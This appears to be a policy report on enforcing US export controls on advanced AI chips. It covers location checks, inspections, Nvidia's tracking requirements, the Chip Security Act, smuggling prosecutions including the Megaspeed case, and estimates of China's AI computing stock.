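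The time the chip takes to sign its reply adds to the error. If that time could vary by 5 milliseconds, the inspector would have to allow another 500 kilometres. Landmarks also need to be close to the chips. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a reply to a landmark there could rule out China only if it arrived within about 1.4 milliseconds.

Tim Fist, a former engineer, said location tracking is accurate to the level of a country, according to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China in most cases, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres within Malaysia. Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary prototype on H100s. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling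 crackdown*. This suggests that the method is practical, but Alphabet has no reason to evade its own tracking. A test against an operator with a strong reason to cheat would be more informative.

The cost is hardly an obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) puts setup and maintenance at less than $1 million over several years, although both papers draw on the same earlier work by Brass and Aarne. Even $12.5 million is about 0.003 percent of what Nvidia's data-centre business earns in a year at its latest quarterly rate.

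A bigger weakness is that the method works only once the chips are installed and online. Smugglers can divert them from a warehouse before then, and chips that never contact a landmark go unnoticed unless someone has a list of the chips that should be reporting.

### Inspections and returns

Physical inspection needs no new technology, and Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective. An inspector picks a sample of chips and compares their serial numbers with official records, but those records are often poor. Export filings show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it has now. Operators in BIS's Data Center Validated End User programme have to keep inventories and report twice a year, but most other operators do not.

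Inspectors can also be too trusting. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with a scheme that allegedly used non-working replicas with serial-number stickers to stand in for servers already sent to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The same trick could fool a lender's engineers if they only counted the servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works. Checking a running chip's identity cryptographically would be even more reliable.

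Video inspections are cheaper than on-site ones, but AI can now generate convincing live video of a server hall. The inspector can make faking harder by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking for randomly chosen chips back. The operator would have 24 to 48 hours to send them to an American embassy or trade office, which would check and return them. The sample could be small. If 5 percent of a large cluster's chips had gone missing, the chance that a request for 45 would include at least one of them is

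1 − (1 − 0.05)^45 ≈ 90%

This is well above the 30 percent needed in the opening example. However, 48 hours might be long enough to fly a chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur, so the deadline would have to be tight. The embassy would also need staff who could recognise a chip with a false serial number. The scheme also needs a register of chips and their owners, which BIS does not have.

BIS could not do all this alone. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still not be enough. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, paid by the industry. A lender could use the same auditors and make their visits a condition of the loan, so BIS and the lender would not each have to send a team.

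### Checking who uses the chips

An operator can keep a chip at its approved site and still rent it to a prohibited customer. This matters more since November 2026, because BIS's rule on remote access depends on who rents the computing and how much. The best evidence is ordinary business records, since a cloud operator has to record how many chips each customer uses in order to bill them. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of the capacity that operators provide, but rate them only moderately effective. An operator could record a Chinese developer's usage under the name of a shell company.

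Patterns of power use and network traffic can help identify what a customer is doing. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but only where the operator cooperated. Even that accuracy can produce many false alarms. Suppose an operator has 1,000 customers, 20 of whom are training large models, and the classifier is right 95 percent of the time for both groups. It would flag 19 of the 20, but also 49 of the other 980, so only 28 percent of its alarms would be correct. An operator could reasonably use it to decide which customers to question, but not which to cut off. Distinguishing a language model from a recommender system, which the November rule exempts, may be harder than distinguishing AI training from other computing.

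Chips can provide stronger evidence through attestation, a signed report of a chip's identity and the software it started with. In principle, attestation could let a developer prove what it ran without revealing its code or data. According to Ansari, the version on the H100 did not support work spread across several chips, but training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands of them. The H100's existing performance counters can track how much arithmetic the chip has done, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and an operator may be able to alter the readings.

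The table combines Ansari's ratings with the methods that Avellar and Grunewald think could be ready in about a year.

| Purpose | Possible now | Ready soon | Needs more research or new hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locate a chip | Site visits, video checks | Delay checks in software, random returns, a chip register | Location hardware that resists tampering |
| Identify its use | Billing records, power readings, classifiers with a cooperative operator | Customer checks across cloud companies, classifiers that are harder to fool | Secure metering on the chip, proof of what a large cluster did |
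| Stop its use | Closing a cloud account | | Remote slowdown or shut-off |

The methods in the last column will not help with chips that lenders are financing today. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering will take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it will take another four years for enough chips to have it. The total of five and a half to eight years is longer than the usual chip loan, which runs three to five years.

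### Nvidia's new requirements

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software, which Nvidia introduced in 2025, had been optional. It uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can give the results to BIS for its audits.

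Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery and apply the November rule on remote access worldwide. It is hiring a chief compliance officer, who will report to both the board and the chief executive. A new vice president will lead a national security team. Nvidia announced the measures the day before Jensen Huang, whom the board had by then brought back as chief executive, was due to face Congress over reports that advanced chips had reached China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The timing makes it hard to know how strictly Nvidia will apply them once the attention fades.

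Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 data-centre chips at the time. That is enough for about a fifth of a gigawatt, by the Middle East Institute's estimate of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, and a small part of what Nvidia has sold. The requirement should raise the number, but Nvidia announced it only for foreign neoclouds. It seems not to cover companies that buy chips for their own use or distributors that never install them. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

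Still, if a neocloud's chips stop reporting and the company has no good explanation, Nvidia can refuse to sell it the next generation, which a bank cannot do. A lender could also require its borrowers to share the Fleet Intelligence results, and would then learn about missing chips much sooner than it would from a quarterly report.

### G42's assurances

In another model, the buyer makes promises to a business partner and to governments. The Emirati company G42 did this in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The two companies signed a binding assurance agreement, developed with the US and UAE governments, that covers security and compliance with export rules. Microsoft could reportedly seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises. G42 has since set up its own compliance framework for American chips, called a Regulated Technology Environment.

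Microsoft is well placed to notice problems because it works with G42 and has its own export approvals to protect. But damages would only compensate Microsoft and, like the lessors' insurance money, would not stop the forbidden use. The US could end G42's licence-free access to chips, which is a stronger threat. Little of the framework is public, so outsiders cannot judge how well G42 checks its customers.

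### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would make companies equip advanced AI chips with location verification before export. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Chip Security Act*, the first requirements would apply within 180 days. Licensed exporters would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, and the Commerce Department would study whether to add further protections, such as tamper detection.

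The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. In early December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it and two other export control bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the plan needed. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that all three were in the House's final version of the defence bill and that Congress was on course to pass it within days. The defence bill was not yet law as of December 9. Congress removed the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill in late 2025, but Nvidia's influence is weaker this time because lawmakers had just questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether he knowingly helped chips reach China.

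How much the Act would change depends on which method the Commerce Department accepts. The draft allows site inspections, statements by companies or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America. If a company's own statement were enough, the law would add little to what exporters already promise. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who helped develop the idea, originally planned to go further and have regulators prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, Reuters reported in May 2025.

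### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, objects that the industry wants proof that the technology works worldwide before it can be required, but opposes the deployment that would provide that proof. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence has made the claim of infeasibility much weaker, though it is still unclear how well the software would withstand a skilled smuggler.

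Some customers object to telling an American company where their machines are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a chip may need to reveal only its general location. A lender or regulator could learn that the chip is in Malaysia without learning the address. This seems a good answer to the objection about location. But software that also collects performance data could reveal how busy a cluster is, which a competitor would like to know, so the operator would want to limit what data the software sends out.

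Security flaws are a more serious concern. Scher and Thiergart say the main risk is theft of a chip's secret key, because whoever has the key can respond in the chip's place from anywhere. An attacker who takes over a landmark server could also falsify the results. Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an older technology for protecting code inside a processor. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 2,000 chips would have to extract 2,000 keys, unless a flaw made it possible to copy them all easily. Ansari argues for making tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, because nobody can make it impossible. That is enough to deter a neocloud with a business to lose, but perhaps not a government with its own chip laboratories.

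Foreign buyers' distrust of remote shut-off is harder to overcome. A shut-off would be very useful to a lessor, who could cut off a defaulting customer without entering the building. Ansari describes one proposal in which a chip slows to 1 percent of its normal speed when its digital licence expires. But the same switch would let Washington disable the chips that another country's hospitals or ministries rely on during a trade dispute, and Ansari thinks many governments would find that unacceptable.

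Supporters of location checks point out that reporting a chip's location does not give anyone the power to turn it off. But a foreign buyer could reasonably expect one to lead to the other, because Foster's original plan combined the two and the Act would direct officials to study further controls. The bill text published by the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, its main House sponsor, suggests that better detection of smuggling could let the US send partners larger shipments with fewer formalities. A data centre in Malaysia that now waits for licences might well accept a location check in return for that.

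Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how rival countries could come to trust such controls. The countries could publish the security design, develop it together, or each supply a security processor and require the two to agree. In their example, doubling the hardware might raise the added cost from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost. These ideas suit a treaty between governments better than a commercial lease. A lender that wanted a shut-off mechanism sooner could let an arbitrator in a neutral country hold the digital key and release it only after a hearing. The US government would have to accept that the arbitrator might refuse.

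## Court cases and investigations: how restricted buyers obtained access

Investigators and journalists have traced three main ways Chinese companies gained access to advanced AI chips they could not simply import. Some bought from intermediaries who hid where the chips were going, some bought through subsidiaries outside China, and others rented computing in a third country. Resale to China needs a licence. Most purchases by Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad have also needed one since late 2023, but most rentals did not until November 2026.

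The criminal cases are nearly all about smuggling. According to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 defendants in six investigations, over semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Investigators tend to detect schemes that leave traces in the United States, such as an American company or a transfer to an American bank. Careful smugglers who work entirely in Asia are less likely to appear in court records, and companies that rent chips almost never appear, because renting was usually not a crime. The number of cases is therefore weak evidence of which route supplied the most computing power.

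The two departments also report that Commerce's monetary penalties for export violations are 18 times as high as under the Biden administration. That comparison covers all kinds of goods, not only AI chips. In February 2026, for example, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over chipmaking machines that went to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The penalty was twice the value of the machines, the legal maximum.

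### Resale through intermediaries

Three American prosecutions give a fair idea of the range.

| Case | Value | Conduct | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | Exported chips, or tried to, with false shipping papers | The company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Four people, Florida | About $3.9 million received from China | Allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through other countries, and tried to send newer chips | Charges in November 2025 |
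| Three men linked to Super Micro, New York | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a Southeast Asian company | Allegedly diverted at least $510 million of them to China within a few weeks | Charges in March 2026 |

Only the Texas pleas are admissions. The other two rows describe allegations. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself, which said the alleged conduct broke its policies.

The $160 million in the Texas case includes attempted exports, so it does not measure how much reached China. Officials seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash in the wider operation.

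The buyers in these schemes seem to have paid mostly with their own money. Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers that began in China. With no loan against the chips, there was no lender to inspect them or ask who would use them. The banks that handled the transfers had a better chance of noticing a problem, since under BIS's 2024 guidance they should question a customer like a small Texas company receiving tens of millions of dollars from China for computer hardware. The Florida defendants allegedly used a company with "Realtor" in its name that did no property business, which a loan officer would probably have asked about if they had needed a loan.

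The Super Micro case would have been harder for a lender to spot. The buyer was a real company placing very large orders, and a lender that looked only at its accounts might have seen its growth as a good sign. Even a visit might not have exposed the problem, given the alleged replica servers described earlier.

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment. A minister said the servers were worth about $390 million. Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls, so its prosecutors need a local offence, such as making a false statement, to bring a case.

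### Purchases by subsidiaries outside China

For about a year after the first controls of October 2022, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could usually buy advanced chips without a licence if it used them outside China. BIS ended that in late 2023 with the ultimate-parent test. Some of the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies own abroad may therefore have been bought legally. BIS restated the test in May 2026, which suggests the agency thought some sellers were misreading or ignoring it.

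A sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in the United States is not an export, because it takes place within the country. The operation that caught Hao Global also led to charges against the head of a Virginia company owned by a Beijing IT firm, for allegedly conspiring to break the export rules. Senators asked Commerce to deal with gaps involving Chinese companies' American subsidiaries in a letter of November 12, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

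The parent company normally pays in these cases, directly or by guaranteeing its subsidiary's debts. A lender has to know who backs the loan, so it would easily identify an ordinary subsidiary. For a purchase outside the US, the link to the parent is often enough to show that the chips need a licence. Company records are less helpful if the Chinese parent has sold its shares in the subsidiary to someone who may not be independent.

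### Renting in third countries before November 2026

Large Chinese companies often did not need to smuggle chips, because they could rent them in Japan, Malaysia or Indonesia. Tencent's contract in Japan and INF Tech's in Indonesia, both described earlier, appear to have been lawful.

Nobody has a reliable total. The Center for Technology and Statecraft's estimates, cited earlier, allow a rough calculation from ByteDance's rentals in the US and the American share of China's remote access. If both are right, the total is at least

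60,000 ÷ 13% ≈ 460,000 Blackwells

The wide range around the ByteDance estimate would put the minimum anywhere from 77,000 to 1.5 million, though.

In a rental, the data-centre operator usually buys the chips, and the customer's contract helps it raise the money. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, paid about $100 million for the 32 racks of chips that INF Tech used, with INF Tech lined up as the customer. A lender that asked Indosat who would use the racks would have learned that the user was a Shanghai company and that no rule generally forbade this.

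BIS now takes a harsher view of some past rentals, but Morrison Foerster's lawyers call that view contestable. The operators have a good case. BIS had told them in writing that it did not control cloud computing, and the Remote Access Security Act would be unnecessary if the law already covered rentals. EconoTimes reports that BIS also said its November rule was meant to close a loophole, and using a loophole is generally legal.

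BIS's old opinions did not protect every rental. Other rules forbade helping with certain military and weapons uses, and BIS warned in May 2025 that an operator could need a licence if it knew a Chinese customer was training AI models for such a purpose. Some rentals may also have been close to disguised sales. If a Chinese company chose and paid for the servers and had sole use of them for most of their working life, a prosecutor could argue that it was the real buyer and the operator was its agent. A court would probably consider who controlled the building, who could resell the chips and who lost money as the chips aged.

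### Megaspeed's purchases and its Chinese customer

US officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud, helped chips reach China. The company denies wrongdoing and faced no public charges as of December 1, 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

Megaspeed began as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese game business, and moved into AI computing in 2023 under its founder, Alice Huang. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The Korean reporter 이 (2026), in *세븐로드에서 메가스피드까지…46억弗 거래의 실체*, puts its dealings at $4.6 billion. *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) cites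 corporate records that connect it to past investment by the Chinese state. Megaspeed's chip purchases would have needed licences if its ultimate parent was in China at the time, but past investment doesn't prove that it was.

Reuters reviewed internal documents that show 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 for controlled Nvidia hardware, with a total value of about $13.3 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*). That total counts deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, so it is not the amount Megaspeed spent. One order, for $804 million of GB300 equipment, involved an American supplier with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US blacklist.

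The documents are more useful on who was paying. Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, appears repeatedly as a customer. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Both work out at about $3.45 million a unit:

$2.12 billion ÷ 615 ≈ $1.52 billion ÷ 440 ≈ $3.45 million

Indosat paid about $3.1 million for each of its 72-chip racks. If Megaspeed's units were racks of the same kind, Alibaba's deposits would have covered roughly the full price of the hardware. Megaspeed would then have needed little bank financing, and Alibaba would have carried much of the risk that a lender or lessor usually takes. This is an inference from prices, and Reuters could not establish which of the deals went ahead.

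A separate $1.1 billion agreement was to add 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity by the end of February 2026. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The number is exactly what 249 of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks deliver in dense 16-bit arithmetic, at 180 petaflops each, so that is probably what it measures. The TPP would be

44,820,000 × 16 ≈ 717 million

or about 60 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Even if Megaspeed was quoting a 4-bit figure for sparse data, which makes a chip look far faster, the agreement would exceed the threshold more than seven times over. No such threshold existed when the companies made the deal.

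Alibaba's involvement suggests Chinese use of the computing, but the documents do not name the end users or show whether anyone in China logged in. The documents also do not show that hardware reached China.

### The chips in Shanghai

The evidence that chips reached China comes from news coverage. Stanciuc reports that The New York Times traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to firms tied to Alice Huang. Bloomberg found Blackwell equipment at a Shanghai data centre linked to her.

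The Shanghai equipment became known through filings about its financing. Shuoyao had pledged one of Nvidia's GB300 racks to a bank for a loan of 96 million yuan, according to *英伟达Blackwell芯片现身上海关联数据中心* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Another firm had raised 90 million yuan through a finance lease on GB200 servers, according to the same article. Shuoyao's loan was about $14 million, around four times what such a rack seems to have cost in Southeast Asia. The bank may have been relying on the borrower's other assets, or on the much higher prices that restricted chips fetch in China.

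These lenders registered the collateral, so they evidently knew what it was. A Chinese bank has little reason to enforce American export rules, and a restricted chip may be better security in China because it is hard to replace. However, outsiders could learn from the filings where the chips were, while a cash purchase would have left no such record.

It is still unknown how the machines got there. Shuoyao called its ties to Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation" (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). Nvidia said all its transactions complied with the laws in force at the time. Both statements could be true even if someone else smuggled the equipment.

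### How the Commerce Department handled the case

According to the official account, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after spotting suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police visited the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

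*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that in August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the agents investigating Megaspeed. Teter wrote that Jeff Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep following the rules in handling the case. Some officials still thought the contact could taint the investigation. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

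Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". A department official also denied that any senior official had interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia, according to the Taiwanese reporter 黃 (2026, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*). The joint statement does not mention the emails or give a reason for the transfer. Senior House Democrats asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the records by December 1. On the public evidence, the case was transferred after Nvidia's lawyer contacted the investigators, but it is not clear that the contact caused the transfer.

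Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 over possible false declarations connected with server purchases. The government has separated this inquiry from any question of espionage (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*). According to Public Trust Tracker, Singapore asked the US for help in September 2025 and said it received "limited information or assistance". Poor cooperation would matter a good deal, because Singapore can search offices and question staff, whereas BIS mostly has to rely on requests.

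BIS put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on its Entity List on November 23, 2026. Sending them items covered by US export rules now requires a licence, which BIS will refuse by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", denied any diversion and promised to "seek all legal avenues" (Liang, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*, 2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said Singapore's own investigation was still under way (Prokerala, *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit*, 2026).

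Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing. A company can apparently cut off a buyer quickly, at least once investigators start asking for records. But Nvidia's decision bound only Nvidia, so until BIS acted, a reseller with older stock and no knowledge of the investigation could still have supplied Megaspeed.

### Jensen Huang's resignation and the questions in Congress

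Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation into Jensen Huang on November 8, after he admitted a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. The relationship is a possible conflict of interest in the export case because Nvidia was allocating scarce chips to her company, Megaspeed. US officials also suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, and it has hired outside lawyers to conduct its own inquiry.

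ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026) reported Jensen Huang's resignation on November 12. He was president and chief executive again by November 25, when CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026) reported that his return had added to the scrutiny from Congress. The board's decision to reinstate him does not settle whether anyone broke export law.

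On December 1, two House committees questioned Jensen Huang in a closed interview that took most of the day. In a written statement released beforehand, he said he believed that Nvidia had complied with every export control and that he had never given Alice Huang sensitive information. He also said that he had not thought she was a spy and that US officials had never warned him about her. "To the best of my knowledge", he wrote, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. He also argued against tighter controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*).

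The committees' Republican leaders were not satisfied. The chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee accused Huang of "willful blindness", according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026). The phrase has some legal weight because the export rules define "knowledge" broadly, but it is one politician's opinion of an interview that the public did not see. Congress then questioned Nvidia's top lawyer that week, while Huang met Jim Himes, the Democrat expected to lead the House Intelligence Committee from January, according to The Star's *Nvidia’s top lawyer questioned by US Congress as Jensen Huang returns* (2026).

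### What a lender could have found

JPMorgan and Citigroup lent $2.8 billion in 2025 to a data-centre operator that did business with Megaspeed, The Information reports in *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks*. The banks may not have realised how close this brought them to Megaspeed. They were lending to the operator, not to Megaspeed, so their first concern would have been whether the operator's customers paid on time.

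BIS did not list Megaspeed until November 2026, so checking its name against government lists before then would not have helped. Researching the company could have revealed its origins in a Chinese game business and its very rapid growth. If the bankers had then asked where the money came from, they might have found Apex, whose registered address is in a Singapore building that Alibaba leases. But that could have reassured them, because a customer backed by Alibaba was likely to pay and renting computing to Alibaba was apparently legal. The most useful warning in 2025 was Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed, which the Justice Department did not make public until November 2026.

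## Measured effects: where the chips went and what Chinese developers could do

Researchers have used sales figures, customs records, satellite images and tests of AI models to estimate how many advanced AI chips China has and how much US controls have held back its AI industry, since court records cannot show either. They agree that the United States has several times as much AI computing power as China. They are much less certain how many chips smugglers have taken to China, how far Chinese models trail American ones, and how much of the gap in computing power or models comes from export controls.

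Researchers usually add up chips of different speeds by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak arithmetic speed relative to the H100's. A B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, counts as 2.3 H100s, and an H20 counts as 0.15. Like TPP, the unit ignores memory, so it undervalues chips like the H20 that are slow at arithmetic but good at running trained models.

### Who has the chips

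Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 5 to 15 percent, largely because researchers count different things.

| What researchers count | China | United States | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips that companies bought | Just over 5% | At least 71%, held by five companies | End of 2025 |
| Chips that ended up in the country | About 10% | 72% | Since 2022 |
| Chips in known clusters | 15% | About 75% | May 2025 |

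The lowest Chinese figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI estimates chip sales from company earnings, analysts' research and press reports, then assigns the chips to buyers. China's share has fallen. The combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

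The ownership count seems to leave out smuggled chips. In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the researchers put the smuggled total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about 3 percent of the world's stock. That implies a world stock of about 22 million. Their other ratios imply that China had about 1.2 million more from legal imports and its own factories, which is 5.5 percent of the world's stock and close to the ownership figure. With the smuggled chips, China's share becomes

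(1.2 million + 0.66 million) ÷ 22 million ≈ 8.5%

This is close to the 10 percent that Epoch AI gets from customs and production records. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a smaller world stock of 17.1 million, perhaps because its count ends earlier.

China's 15 percent share in Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* is calculated from records of individual clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers could verify. China's share could still be below 15 percent, because most American chips are missing from the dataset too. A few clusters can also change the result considerably. The website *US vs China* uses the same dataset's March 2025 figures of 850,000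 H100-equivalents for the US and 110,000 for China, a ratio of nearly 8 to 1, while the May shares give a ratio of 5 to 1.

The customs count is probably the best guide to where the chips are, because it can include smuggled chips if Chinese customs recorded them. But no count of chips in China includes those Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts these rentals at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The rough calculation in the previous section gave at least 460,000 Blackwells, also about 1 million H100-equivalents, though both figures may come from the same research. Rentals on that scale would add about 50% to the computing power China had at home at the end of 2025. The 2027 forecast predates the November rule on remote access, so it is probably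 out of date.

### The size of the smuggling trade

According to the best-known estimate, smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a 90 percent chance that the true number was between 20,000 and 800,000. The estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS working paper by Grunewald and Fist (2025). Epoch AI and the newsletter ChinaTalk have since produced estimates that run to the end of 2025.

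| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | H100-equivalents to the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) | |
| ChinaTalk | | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

CNAS multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year. Epoch AI borrowed this method for part of its estimate, and assumed that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and that each sold 204 to 12,000 chips. The geometric middle of each range is about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, which gives

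75 × 1,600 = 120,000 chips

Epoch AI also assumes that some buyers bypass the sellers and arrange their own smuggling. Its central estimate is that sellers handle 82 percent of the trade, which raises the total to about 146,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from sales per seller, for which the largest possible value is almost 60 times the smallest.

For the other part of its estimate, Epoch AI started from the export side, adding up the chips in indictments and press investigations and then adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10 and 80 percent of the trade, with a central estimate of 25 percent. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from known cases actually reached China, the total would be 600,000 at a 25 percent detection rate and 1.5 million at 10 percent.

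The Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations account for 252,000 of the about 282,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases, or 89 percent, and no court has ruled on either. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the 136,000 or more Nvidia chips that the company imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 could be in China or in a warehouse somewhere else, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

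The similarity of the three estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks, because ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward and Epoch AI reused parts of the CNAS model. Trade records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An importer has less reason to hide the goods from Chinese customs than from Malaysian customs, because selling these chips in China is legal. At an assumed $400,000 for an eight-chip server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 64,000 chips.

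Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of SemiAnalysis write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is about 750,000 chips, using the Middle East Institute's estimate of 500,000 chips per gigawatt. If half were Blackwells, they would equal about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range, though the SemiAnalysis total may include chips that arrived in 2026.

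Nanos and colleagues' public evidence is that China reports receiving 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Much of that difference is innocent, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. They therefore look at prices. The servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 cost about $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines. This is good evidence that many contained AI chips, but it does not give a reliable count, and some of the chips may have been licensed.

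### What Huawei can make

Chinese companies can also buy domestic AI chips, above all Huawei's Ascend line. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. That is about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million, but Nvidia's chips are much faster. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output for 2026 comes to

880,000 ÷ 23 million ≈ 4%

of Nvidia's, and the share reaches only 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's error ranges. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100 of 2022.

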